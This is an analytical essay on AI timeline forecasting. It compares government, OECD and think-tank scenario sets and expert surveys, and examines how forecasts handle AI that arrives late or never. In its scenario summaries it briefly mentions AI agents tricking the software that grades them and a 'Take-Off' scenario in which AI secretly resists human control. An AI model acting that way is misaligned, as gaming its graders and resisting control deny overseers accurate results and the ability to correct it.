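But the modest ending depends on whether obstacles to adoption persist, not on a ceiling on capability. These obstacles include unreliable systems, public distrust and organisations that don't change how they work, and only reliability is partly a matter of capability. Even if capabilities stopped improving for good in 2030, AI could still have a large economic effect if firms spent the following decades learning to use what they had. Both endings could also happen in the same world, because one is about what AI can do and the other is about how far people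 use it. For example, a new design might appear in 2038 in a country whose firms had barely adopted the models of 2030.

Neither "Slow Burn" nor "Open Frontier", the two branches with the lowest capability score, has an ending in which AI stays below the transformative level for good. Progress slows in "Open Frontier" because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The Government Office for Science expects capabilities in that branch to keep improving gradually during the 2030s, and allows that transformative AI may arrive "within the decade". If that means the 2030s, it would come well before the 2046 cut-off for late arrival. The Office seems to use "transformative" more loosely than Ord does, since it also applies the word to "Augmented Growth", where AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Branches with the same score for 2030 can therefore end with transformative AI within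 ten years, decades later or, if the reader supplies that ending, never.

### Several causes in one box

Hobbs and colleagues list many possible causes of their "Progress Stalls" branch. Larger models or more training in reasoning might stop yielding gains. Companies might run out of computing power or data, investors might leave, the public might resist, or governments might halt development, on purpose or by accident. Technical limits might also stop progress even with ample money and public support.

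How long the stall would last depends on which of these causes is behind it, since investors can return within a few years but a ban lasts as long as governments keep it up. Hobbs and colleagues do not rank the causes, so readers who want to estimate the length have to choose one themselves.

Their historical parallels also conflict. The parallel they assign to this branch is the speed of airliners, which has been flat for some sixty years and so suggests a lasting ceiling. But when they argue that the branch is plausible, they compare a shortage of new algorithms to the AI winters, which ended and so suggest a delay.

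Combining causes loses information that Hobbs and colleagues could have kept even with a short horizon. They could have split the branch by cause without making any claim about 2060. Nobody in 2030 could see how long a stall would last, but people could often see what had caused it, such as a treaty closing the largest data centres or investors no longer paying for new ones. Stalls with different causes would look quite different in company accounts, electricity demand and law, even at the same level of capability.

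Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, mostly in computer science and robotics, and one of their questions was when, "if ever", AI would exceed human performance at most relevant tasks. Some experts expected fairly slow progress up to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the fastest branch in later decades, which is roughly a belief in late arrival. Others doubted that AI would match people even over decades, which is close to a belief in a lasting ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues report both views briefly, after the scenarios, and give neither its own branch. That makes sense with a horizon of 2030, because someone from either camp could describe 2030 in much the same way.

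### Four hours in 2030, twelve hours in 2026

A stall has to happen at some capability level, and the OECD set specifies that level as a number. For software, Hobbs and colleagues started from 137-minute tasks, the longest that AI could finish half the time according to the data they used. They then applied a different growth rule in each branch.

| Branch | Rule for the length of software tasks | Length in mid-2030 | When tasks reach one month, if the rule continues |
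|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | never |
| Progress Slows | each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before | 2 days | about 2041 |
| Progress Continues | doubles every seven months | 24 days | late 2030 |
| Progress Accelerates | each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before | more than a month | about 2029 |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues think the measure stops being useful beyond a month, which they count as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. They also count a day as 24 hours, so "2 days" means 48 hours of work, more than most people do in a week.

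The date of 2041 comes from adding up doubling times that keep getting longer. A month is 320 times as long as 137 minutes, so AI needs about 8.3 doublings to get from 137 minutes to a month. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 1.3 times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 months. For 8.3 doublings that is about 184 months, or a little over fifteen years, counted from late 2025.

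If the scenarios continue past 2030, "Progress Slows" is a delay of about ten years compared with "Progress Continues", whereas "Progress Stalls" becomes a lasting ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues needed a simple rule for the next five years and chose a flat line for "Progress Stalls". They do not claim that the line would stay flat forever, but readers could easily take it as a claim about later decades.

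The four-hour figure went out of date almost immediately. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figure of 12 hours for the month of publication.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR has since revised its tests. The 137 minutes appears to be GPT-5's result on the old tests, and it scores 214 minutes on the revised ones. (Hobbs and colleagues also give GPT-5's figure as 217 minutes in one place, which is probably a copying slip, since 137 minutes is two hours and 17 minutes.) Scaling the plateau by the same ratio raises it from roughly four and a half hours to about seven. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which would reduce the 12 hours to a little under ten at worst. Even after both adjustments, AI had passed the OECD's plateau. It had also exceeded all four of the rules in the table, including the one for accelerating progress.

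This result rules out a stall that began in 2025, but late arrival and a ceiling at a higher level both remain possible. Progress could still stop in 2028 and resume in the 2050s. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. Rejecting the whole branch because its number was wrong would discard both possibilities.

The British set is less exposed to this problem, because the Government Office for Science describes what people will still do better than AI and deliberately avoids tracking individual models. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but still lags behind skilled people at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive judgements. Such a description goes out of date more slowly than a number of hours, but it is harder to check, because reasonable people could disagree for years about whether AI negotiates as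 well as a skilled person.

### Yes or no

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), whose "Plateau" branch came up earlier, built its set more formally. Its *The future of AI* (2025) has five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG explains in a separate account of its method that it began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gave 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. It then threw out the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

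One of the nine questions is whether AI has automated AI research. The answer is yes if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast, even if no company uses them for it. Because the question is about ability, slow adoption doesn't change the answer. This threshold is also lower than Ord's, since tripling the speed of AI research is a much narrower feat than doubling the pace of all science and technology.

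The question has no date attached, and the stories end in 2029, so a "no" means "not by 2029". That answer covers worlds in which AI automates its own research in 2031, in 2055 or never. Three possible answers ("by 2029", "later" and "never") would have separated late arrival from no arrival. They would also have raised the number of combinations from 512 to 768, a substantial but manageable increase, since the team was going to discard most of them anyway.

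The method also leaves out most of the causes of a stall. The Centre for Future Generations considered including a data shortage, a global recession and a limited supply of chips, but dropped all three from its final nine factors because they influence the future mainly through the factors it kept, especially automated research. This is a sound way to avoid double counting, but it hides the difference between a "no" caused by a recession, which will probably become a "yes" when the economy recovers, and a "no" caused by a fundamental limit, which may not.

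In the "Plateau" story by the Centre for Future Generations, models run short of good data in 2025 and 2026. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors lose interest in ever-larger data centres. Early in 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt to break through, with a training run five times larger than that of any public model.

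In the ending called "A bright winter", the run yields only modest gains. Share prices collapse, weaker start-ups fold, and by 2029 people think of AI as one useful tool among many. In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. The new system works reliably for much longer stretches, and a rival soon releases the weights (the numbers needed to run a model) of a comparable system. By the end of 2027 outsiders have stripped away its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

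A single branch can therefore contain both a stall that lasts until the story ends and a stall that a breakthrough ends within about a year. Neither quite fits late arrival or a lasting ceiling. The breakthrough comes far too early for late arrival, and the story stops in 2029 without reaching transformative AI. "A bright winter" is closer to a ceiling, but the word "winter" suggests that progress will resume. The branch's summary is firmer than either ending. It describes AI that settles into narrow uses "without achieving general intelligence", so someone who read only the summary would conclude that the branch describes a lasting ceiling.

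The yes-or-no coding also shaped the rest of the branch. The Centre for Future Generations discarded every combination that paired an escalating contest between the United States and China with a "no" on automated research, because it thought AI was unlikely to become a top security priority without the explosive gains. It also treated alignment as less pressing in the "no" branch. Both assumptions are reasonable if everybody knows that AI has peaked, but they fit late arrival less well, because a government that expected the breakthrough in 2045 might start racing for it long before then.

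The story's dates have already proved wrong. It puts the plateau in late 2026, but Epoch AI's index of capabilities was still rising in September of that year at about the pace of the previous two years. The British set runs until 2028, so it is too early to show that it is wrong.

### How fast, but not how far

All three sets are organised by how fast AI progresses. The Government Office for Science's first question about capability is how rapidly AI will improve, and it groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues have four branches, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Centre for Future Generations' main axis runs from "gradual" to "fast".

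Speed over a few years is a poor guide to how capable AI eventually becomes. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale. If it grew by 20 per cent a year for five years and then stopped permanently, it would reach about 2.5 times its starting level. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year but never stopped, it would pass that level after about 46 years. If the threshold were three times the starting level, only the slow path would cross it, after about 56 years. A scenario set that ended after five years and sorted its branches by speed would still put the first path in a fast-progress branch and the second in a slow-progress branch.

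The OECD paper has a smaller version of this problem. It presents "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates" as two different worlds, but Hobbs and colleagues note that exponential growth could take AI to the level of their fastest branch by 2037 even without acceleration. The first world might therefore turn into the second within a few more years.

It is still sensible to measure the speed of AI progress, because governments care about how much time they have to prepare and researchers have data on speed. Nobody has data on where AI capabilities will finally stop improving, but experts can use some evidence to argue about the next doubling of METR's task length.

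### Few branches

Scenario sets also have to be short, because few officials will read dozens of scenarios about AI. For its first set, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined the two extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 possible scenarios. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five that were most diverse and informative. A late arrival and a lasting ceiling are indistinguishable in 2030, so a second scenario that differed only in that respect would have added little to the set.

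But the shortage of room can't be the whole explanation. The economist Anton Korinek published a set in 2023 with only three scenarios, and it separates the two: in one, AI never takes over all human work, and in the others AGI arrives in about twenty years or about five. (Twenty years is right at the cut-off for late arrival.)

The three merged sets are all larger than his, but they use the extra room for other things. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variations to their four branches. Most of the variations change which abilities improve, as in "Forgetful AI", where memory lags behind, and "Digital-Only AI", where robots lag behind. The British set has two branches with the same low level of capability, to show what happens when openly available models catch up with private ones. CFG has ten endings. Each set could have replaced one of these distinctions with the one between late arrival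 and a lasting ceiling, but that probably wouldn't have been more useful to a reader interested in 2030.

### The trouble with "never"

Forecasters have good reason to be wary of saying that a technology will never arrive, and that wariness is evident in the British set. "Slow Burn" was called "AI Disappoints" in the first set. When the Government Office for Science revised the scenario, it wanted to show that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", though its most advanced abilities might be slow to arrive. This moved the scenario away from a ceiling and towards a delay, which was a reasonable change given how much AI had improved since 2023.

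It is less clear that a scenario set needs to follow the evidence so closely. The same set has a "Take-Off" scenario in which AI secretly resists human control while running critical systems. That scenario can be useful for testing a plan even if nobody believes it will happen, and a scenario in which AI stops improving for good could be useful in the same way. But a take-off can be over by 2030, so a writer can describe all of it within the set, whereas a ceiling would only become interesting around 2050.

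A ceiling also makes a dull story, because 2060 looks much like 2050, with slightly better software and more people using it. Late arrival gives writers a breakthrough to describe. This may be why both extended accounts of a stall, the British outlook and one of CFG's two endings, include a breakthrough that ends it.

### The case for merging

The best defence of the merged branch is that the two worlds are the same until progress resumes. In the table of invented histories, paths B and C both stall in 2029 and differ only from 2045. A policy's effects before 2030 are identical on both paths, so they give no reason to choose different policies for the two paths. Its effects after 2030 can differ, but this matters today only if the government can't change the policy later. A three-year grant scheme, for example, would do equally well on either path.

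Governments can also replace their scenarios. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023 and published a new one in 2026. If it keeps releasing a set every three years, it will publish about six more before 2045, each with better evidence about whether the stall is ending. A minister who reads the current set must face a general election by August 2029 and has little reason to work out what AI will do in 2050.

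Splitting the branch would also mean dropping another scenario, because the set has only five places. A second version of "Slow Burn" might replace "Open Frontier", in which criminals launch frequent cyberattacks and rogue AI systems cause service outages. Officials would then lose a warning about the next few years in exchange for a story identical to the first "Slow Burn" until its epilogue. The split might also give readers the false impression that somebody can tell in 2026 which epilogue is right.

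This argument is largely right for short-lived policies, but it makes two assumptions that do not fully hold for the three sets. The first is that users plan only as far ahead as the set does. The health department in England adapted the British scenarios for its own use, and the Government Office for Science presents this as a model for others. The department wanted to put its plans under the greatest pressure, which very capable AI does in many ways, so it assumed high AI capability, used only the three scenarios that have it, and extended each of them further into the future. This removed the branch that covers both late arrival and a ceiling, even though the health service needs well over a decade to train a consultant. A hospital that hired fewer trainees because it expected very capable AI would be in trouble if that AI came thirty years late, and in worse trouble if it never came.

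The second assumption is that a merged branch leaves open what happens after the horizon. But the British outlook runs to 2040, the OECD's comparison is with a plateau that has already lasted sixty years, and CFG's summary has AI settling into narrow uses. Each of these nudges readers towards one ending. Writers who want to keep a single branch could avoid this by stating the cause of the stall and explicitly leaving the rest open, as in "progress has stopped by 2030 because investors have left, and nobody yet knows for how long".

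## How can a forecast allow for "never"?

A scenario writer can leave open what follows a stall, but a forecaster can assign a probability to every outcome, including the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Few published forecasts do this cleanly, which affects what their headline dates mean.

### A forecast that adds up to less than 100 per cent

A forecast of an arrival date is usually a curve. For each year, it gives the chance that AI will have reached some capability level by then, starting near zero and rising. If the forecaster is sure that AI will get there eventually, the curve climbs to 100 per cent. Otherwise it flattens out below 100 per cent, and the remaining gap is the forecast probability that AI never gets there.

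A forecast might consist of ten equally likely futures. AI arrives in eight of them, in 2031, 2034, 2038, 2044, 2050, 2062, 2080 and 2120, and never arrives in the other two, so the probability of "never" is 20 per cent. The average arrival date across all ten is undefined because "never" is not a year. Treating it as infinitely far away makes the average infinite, which is no more useful. The average of the eight dates is 2057, but that describes only the futures in which AI arrives.

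The median works better. AI has arrived in five of the ten futures by 2050, so 2050 is the median date even though two of the futures have no date. But if six of the ten futures had been "never", there would be no median date, because AI would arrive in only four. A median date therefore exists only if arrival is more likely than not.

Many forecasters avoid this problem by quoting a median that is conditional on arrival. In the example, half of the eight arrivals have happened by 2044, so the conditional median is six years earlier than the overall one. A conditional median always exists, and it lets people who disagree about whether AI will arrive compare their views on when. But it is always earlier than the overall median, and it is easy to misquote. If *p* is the never-probability, the overall median is the year in which the conditional curve reaches 0.5/(1 − *p*), which is 62.5 per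 cent when *p* is 20 per cent and 83 per cent when *p* is 40 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, nobody can name a year by which arrival is 90 per cent likely unless they put the probability of "never" below 10 per cent. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, gives an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126, which leaves a tenth of the probability at each end. If the forecast covers all outcomes, the tenth after 2126 includes both very late arrivals and "never". Both count as a lasting ceiling for planning purposes, so the forecast gives that outcome about one chance in ten. If Ord drew the curve only for futures in which AI does arrive, the chance of "never" would have to be added.

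Ord describes another forecast in a way that leaves out "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability for when this will arrive among American presidential terms, with 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that and the remaining 24 per cent for later terms. This leaves no probability that such a system never arrives.

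### Forty per cent by 2050

The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), because the Institute asked separately whether AGI would arrive and when. It surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

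The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80 per cent gives the overall chances.

| Year | Chance by then, if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Overall chance by then |
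|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises evenly. The Institute's heading for these results omits the condition and reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40 per cent.

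The table gives about a 33 per cent chance of AGI by the 2046 cut-off, about 47 per cent for arrival later this century, and 20 per cent for no AGI this century. The panel's most likely outcome is therefore late arrival, though this is for AGI as the Institute defines it, not for Ord's transformative AI.

The panel's last 20 per cent covers more than the possibility that AGI never arrives. It also includes worlds in which AGI arrives in 2110, and worlds in which AI is capable enough but is too expensive or kept off the market by its owner. It includes worlds in which AGI exists but the panelists can't agree that it does, and worlds in which the panel no longer exists. The panel could also err in the other direction, because a majority might declare that AGI exists when it doesn't.

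Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport. If I am certain that exactly 40 per cent of panelists will say AGI exists, then the chance that most of them will say so is zero, but a reader could take "40 per cent" to be the chance of AGI. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the panel, describes an error in how the Institute had presented an earlier, broadly similar question. The blogger titotal published a full explanation, and the Institute corrected its report.

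The figure of 40 per cent by 2050 is also approximate because it combines the median answers to two different questions, 80 per cent and 2050, which may come from different people. Here are three invented experts whose median answers match the panel's.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year, if so | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2035 | 90% | 86% |
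| Ben | 80% | 2060 | 30% | 24% |
| Cy | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40 per cent, but the middle overall chance is 25 per cent. If instead Ana had said 2050, Ben 2035 and Cy 2070, the two medians would be unchanged, but the middle overall chance would be about 48 per cent. To get the middle overall chance right, the Institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers together before taking the median.

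### Surveys with a box for "never", and surveys without one

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups, mostly AI researchers, in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents either chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that science continued without major disruption, which rules out collapse as a reason for answering "never".

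Of the 170 respondents, 2 ticked "never" at the 10 per cent mark, 7 at the 50 per cent mark and 28 at the 90 per cent mark. A tick at the 90 per cent mark means that the respondent thinks the chance of AI ever arriving stays below 90 per cent, not that AI will never arrive. So about one respondent in six put the chance that AI never arrives above 10 per cent, one in 24 put it above 50 per cent, and only two people put it above 90 per cent.

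Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, the effect is small at the 50 per cent mark, where the median was 2040. At the 90 per cent mark, the median was 2075. Counting the 28 people as later than any date would put that median at about the 60th percentile of those who gave a year, instead of the 50th, so it would be later.

Their averages also show that a mean is sensitive to extreme answers even without any "nevers". The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, while the median was 2040. With 163 answers, one person choosing the year 5000 instead of 2081 would make the mean about 18 years later.

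The form of the question can matter as much as who answers it. Müller and Bostrom also publish votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent chose "never" and 41 per cent chose more than fifty years. Each person could pick only one answer, so a vote for "never" was a best guess, not a small probability within a forecast spread over several outcomes. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is also a far higher bar than doing the work of most professions. On the same day, only 14 per cent said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

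The surveys run by AI Impacts, a research group, have a different limitation. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 researchers about various milestones. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible type of curve, to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves.

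Averaging whole curves is a good way to combine opinions. If every curve could level off below 100 per cent, the average curve would level off at the right height, and mismatched medians would not be a problem. But a gamma curve always rises to 100 per cent. Suppose a researcher gives a 40 per cent chance within fifty years and thinks the rest is mostly "never". The simplest gamma curve, which has a constant yearly chance, would give 64 per cent within a hundred years and 87 per cent within two hundred, replacing most of the researcher's "never" with late arrival.

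This has little effect on dates in the next few decades, where the curve stays close to the answers, but it makes distant dates hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues report a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, which put the date for all tasks 45 years away and the date for all occupations at 2136. A difference in wording is therefore enough to move nearly the same milestone from the edge of late arrival to a date too distant for almost any plan.

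Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and others gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The people who gave years forecast much earlier arrival, with a 50 per cent chance of AI doing all tasks in 17 years, against 34 years for the other group. The possibility of "never" might be part of the reason, because someone who thinks the chance will never reach 90 per cent has no correct number of years to give, but can easily give a low probability for 50 years. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in all three surveys and did not single out a cause.

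In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters gave probabilities for fixed years, which leaves room for "never" without asking about it. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median chances that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Superforecasters gave 1, 20.5 and 74.8 per cent, and the experts gave 3, 45.5 and 85 per cent. That leaves 25 per cent and 15 per cent respectively for everything else, which includes arrival after 2100, "never" and a stubborn Bostrom. (He was born in 1973, so by 2100 the forecasters were presumably using him as shorthand for informed opinion.)

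The tournament also asked for the date of "advanced AI", a system that passes several tests including a two-hour adversarial conversation, and wanted a 90 per cent interval. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with an interval of 2035 to 2120. That interval leaves at most 5 per cent for "never" and everything after 2120, whereas the same group left a quarter of its probability for after 2100 on another question. The tests for advanced AI are an easier target, but the answer format must also have kept the forecasters from expressing some of their doubt.

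In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070, lower than the 21 per cent they had given for Bostrom's verdict by 2050. This time AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally profound. When Hadshar and the Institute defined transformative AI as annual world economic growth above 15 per cent, the figure for 2070 fell to 3.8 per cent. A quoted chance of "never" or "not this century" therefore needs to specify which event is being forecast.

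Since the 2022 tournament, superforecasters have brought their dates for AGI forward, but their probability of no AGI by 2100 has changed much less. In 2022 they gave about 21 per cent for AGI by 2050, and in 2026 their median answers imply 40 per cent by 2047. Over the same period, their probability of no AGI by 2100 went from 25 to 20 per cent. The two definitions of AGI differ, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that people who see fast progress mostly bring their dates forward and keep a similar probability that their whole picture is badly wrong.

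Metaculus, a public forecasting site, allows for "never" in date questions whose range of years has an open upper bound, because forecasters can put some of their probability beyond that bound. This share combines late arrival with no arrival at all. The site's median includes it, so unlike the Institute's 2050, it is a median over all outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's median for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. With a median so close, the share beyond the bound is probably small, although the median alone isn't enough to determine its size.

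### A model in which AI always arrives in the end

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses very little information to estimate when AGI might arrive. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI.

The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson starts with a guess at the chance of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability, and lowers the estimate after each failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(300 + *n*), and the chance that the first *n* years all fail is 299/(299 + *n*). The number of years until success has a beta-geometric distribution.

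As *n* grows, 299/(299 + *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the model implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. The probability of arrival reaches 50 per cent after 299 years and 90 per cent after 2,691. The average waiting time is infinite, so a forecast can lack a finite average date even when its probability of "never" is zero. The model spreads probability over every yearly chance between 0 and 1 but puts no separate weight on exactly 0, the only value at which AGI would never arrive. Any higher yearly chance, even one in a million, makes arrival certain given enough time.

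To allow for "never", Davidson adds a separate weight for AGI being impossible. He uses 10 per cent for his central estimate and 20 per cent for his most conservative one. With a weight of 20 per cent and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failure to build AGI by 2020 raises the weight on impossibility to 23 per cent. Including that weight lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent. With a much more optimistic first-trial probability of 1/10, the same failure raises the weight to 67 per cent. Davidson finds so large an increase implausible and treats it as a reason to reject such optimistic starting points.

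His central estimate of AGI by 2100 is only 20 per cent. Most of the other 80 per cent belongs to arrival after 2100 rather than never, since he initially gave impossibility just 10 per cent. He deliberately left out how good AI has become, so these numbers are not suitable as a forecast in 2026. They do show that a forecast can give a high probability to no AGI by 2100 and a low one to "never" in the strong sense.

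### What each year of waiting does to the odds

Suppose that years go by and transformative AI does not arrive. Both late arrival and "never" predicted that, so neither is refuted, but "never" predicted it with certainty. The never-probability therefore rises, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If *p* is the never-probability at the start, and S(*t*) is the chance that an eventual arrival has still not happened after *t* years, then

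P(never | none by *t*) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)S(*t*)).

The top line is the share of futures in which AI never comes. The bottom line adds the share in which it will come but hasn't yet. An example with *p* = 20 per cent and S(*t*) halving every 24 years from 2026, first in 2050, shows how fast the result changes. These inputs are illustrative, though the 20 per cent and the 2050 date come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

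| Year, with no arrival so far | S(*t*) | Chance of "never" | Chance of arrival in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 2036 | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| 2050 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2074 | 25% | 50% | 13% |

The odds of "never" start at 1 to 4 and double with each half-life that passes without AI, reaching 1 to 2 in 2050 and evens in 2074. On these numbers, a decade without AI is weak evidence for "never". Someone who expects AI much sooner should shift toward "never" faster, because with a half-life of five years the odds would reach evens by 2036.

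If a forecaster starts with *p* = 0, the formula keeps the chance of "never" at zero however long they wait, and each empty decade can only push their expected date back. This is true of the gamma curves that AI Impacts fitted, and of Davidson's model before he added the extra weight. To be able to learn that there is a ceiling, a forecaster has to give it some probability at the start.

Ord puts half of his probability for transformative AI before 2038 and a tenth after about 2126. If 2038 comes without it, that tenth becomes a fifth, and the other four-fifths goes to arrival within the following 88 years. So on his view, even a clear miss of his median date would mostly be a reason to expect a later arrival.

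Forecasters who are unsure how fast AI will come can also shift probability towards slower timelines when it fails to arrive. A forecaster might give 20 per cent to "never", 40 per cent to a fast world with a half-life of five years and 40 per cent to a slow world with a half-life of fifty. After twenty years without arrival, the fast world would be down to 5 per cent, "never" up to 38 per cent and the slow world up to 57 per cent. The delay counts mainly against the fast world, and late arrival is still the most likely outcome. Davidson found the same effect when he gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 had dropped from a third to 7 per cent.

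These calculations use only the fact that AI has not arrived. An observer in 2050 would also know whether AI was still improving and, if not, what had stopped it. If AI had stalled for a long time, and such a stall were three times as likely under a ceiling as under late arrival, the table's 2050 odds on "never" would rise from 1:2 to 3:2, or 60 per cent. If AI were instead just below the threshold and still climbing, and that were three times as likely under late arrival, "never" would drop to about 14 per cent. The factor of three is invented, and in practice it would have to be estimated from the causes of the stall.

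### The letter in the desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies a problem in which it is partly right to think that the longer we wait, the closer we must be. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that your assistant put it in your desk, which has eight drawers, and if so it is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one at a time and don't find it.

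The easiest way to solve the problem is to split the probability into ten equal parts, one for each of the eight drawers and two for "somewhere else". Each empty drawer removes one part, so after *n* empty drawers, 10 − *n* parts are left, and 8 − *n* of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − *n*)/(10 − *n*), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − *n*).

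| Empty drawers | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The chance of ever finding the letter in the desk falls while the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises. Falk and colleagues point out that waiting can work the same way. In their example, a tourist waits late at night at a stop where buses come every half hour if the route is still running, as 60 per cent of routes are at that hour. At the start, the chance of a bus in the next five minutes is 10 per cent. After 25 minutes with no bus, it has risen to 20 per cent, even though the chance that the route is running has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent.

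Both examples have a fixed end, at the eighth drawer and at midnight, so each failure leaves fewer places where success could still be. In the table of waiting for AI, the chance of arrival in the next ten years falls from 20 to 13 per cent, because a constant half-life has no fixed end. Whether a long wait should make anyone expect AI *soon* depends on whether the wait has a fixed end or a constant half-life.

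Some views of AI do resemble the desk. Davidson describes one in which AGI is very likely to exist by the time developers use as much computation as all of evolution did. He spreads 80 per cent of the probability evenly over the doublings of computation between a lower level and that one, and leaves 20 per cent for AGI needing more. On this view, each failed doubling raises the chance that the next will succeed. Davidson warns that his own main model handles such endpoints badly, because in it the chance of success only falls with each failure.

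But the drawers in this desk stand for doublings of computation, and developers don't open them at a steady rate. When computation grows fourfold a year, they open two drawers a year. If only chip efficiency improved, at 1.28 times a year, one doubling would take about 2.8 years. Suppose growth slowed to that rate after four of the eight drawers had turned out to be empty. The chance of success in the next drawer would have risen from 10 to 17 per cent, but the chance of success in the next year would have fallen from 20 to about 6 per cent.

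## How would growth, wages and the spread of AI differ?

In either scenario, how most people live would depend on growth, wages and how much firms use AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) links wages to whether machines ever take over all human work. It defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can perform. This threshold differs from Ord's, but it is the relevant one for wages.

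### Tasks and the automation frontier

Korinek and Suh divide work into tiny tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and reading students' faces. They suggest measuring each task's complexity by the computation a machine needs to do it, which can differ greatly from how hard the task feels to a person. A computer can add two numbers in a single operation, but walking over uneven ground takes a vast number of operations.

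Machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, called the automation frontier, and can replace workers in those tasks. Only people can do more complex tasks. The frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has.

Different tasks cannot easily replace one another. They are complements, like the ingredients of a cake, where extra flour is little use to a baker who has run out of eggs. Total output is

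Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where y(i) is the amount of work that goes into tasks of complexity i, Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity up to i, and A is general productivity. The number σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, which makes the tasks complements.

Wages depend on whether workers are scarce compared with machines. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers, then workers are scarce as long as

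K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

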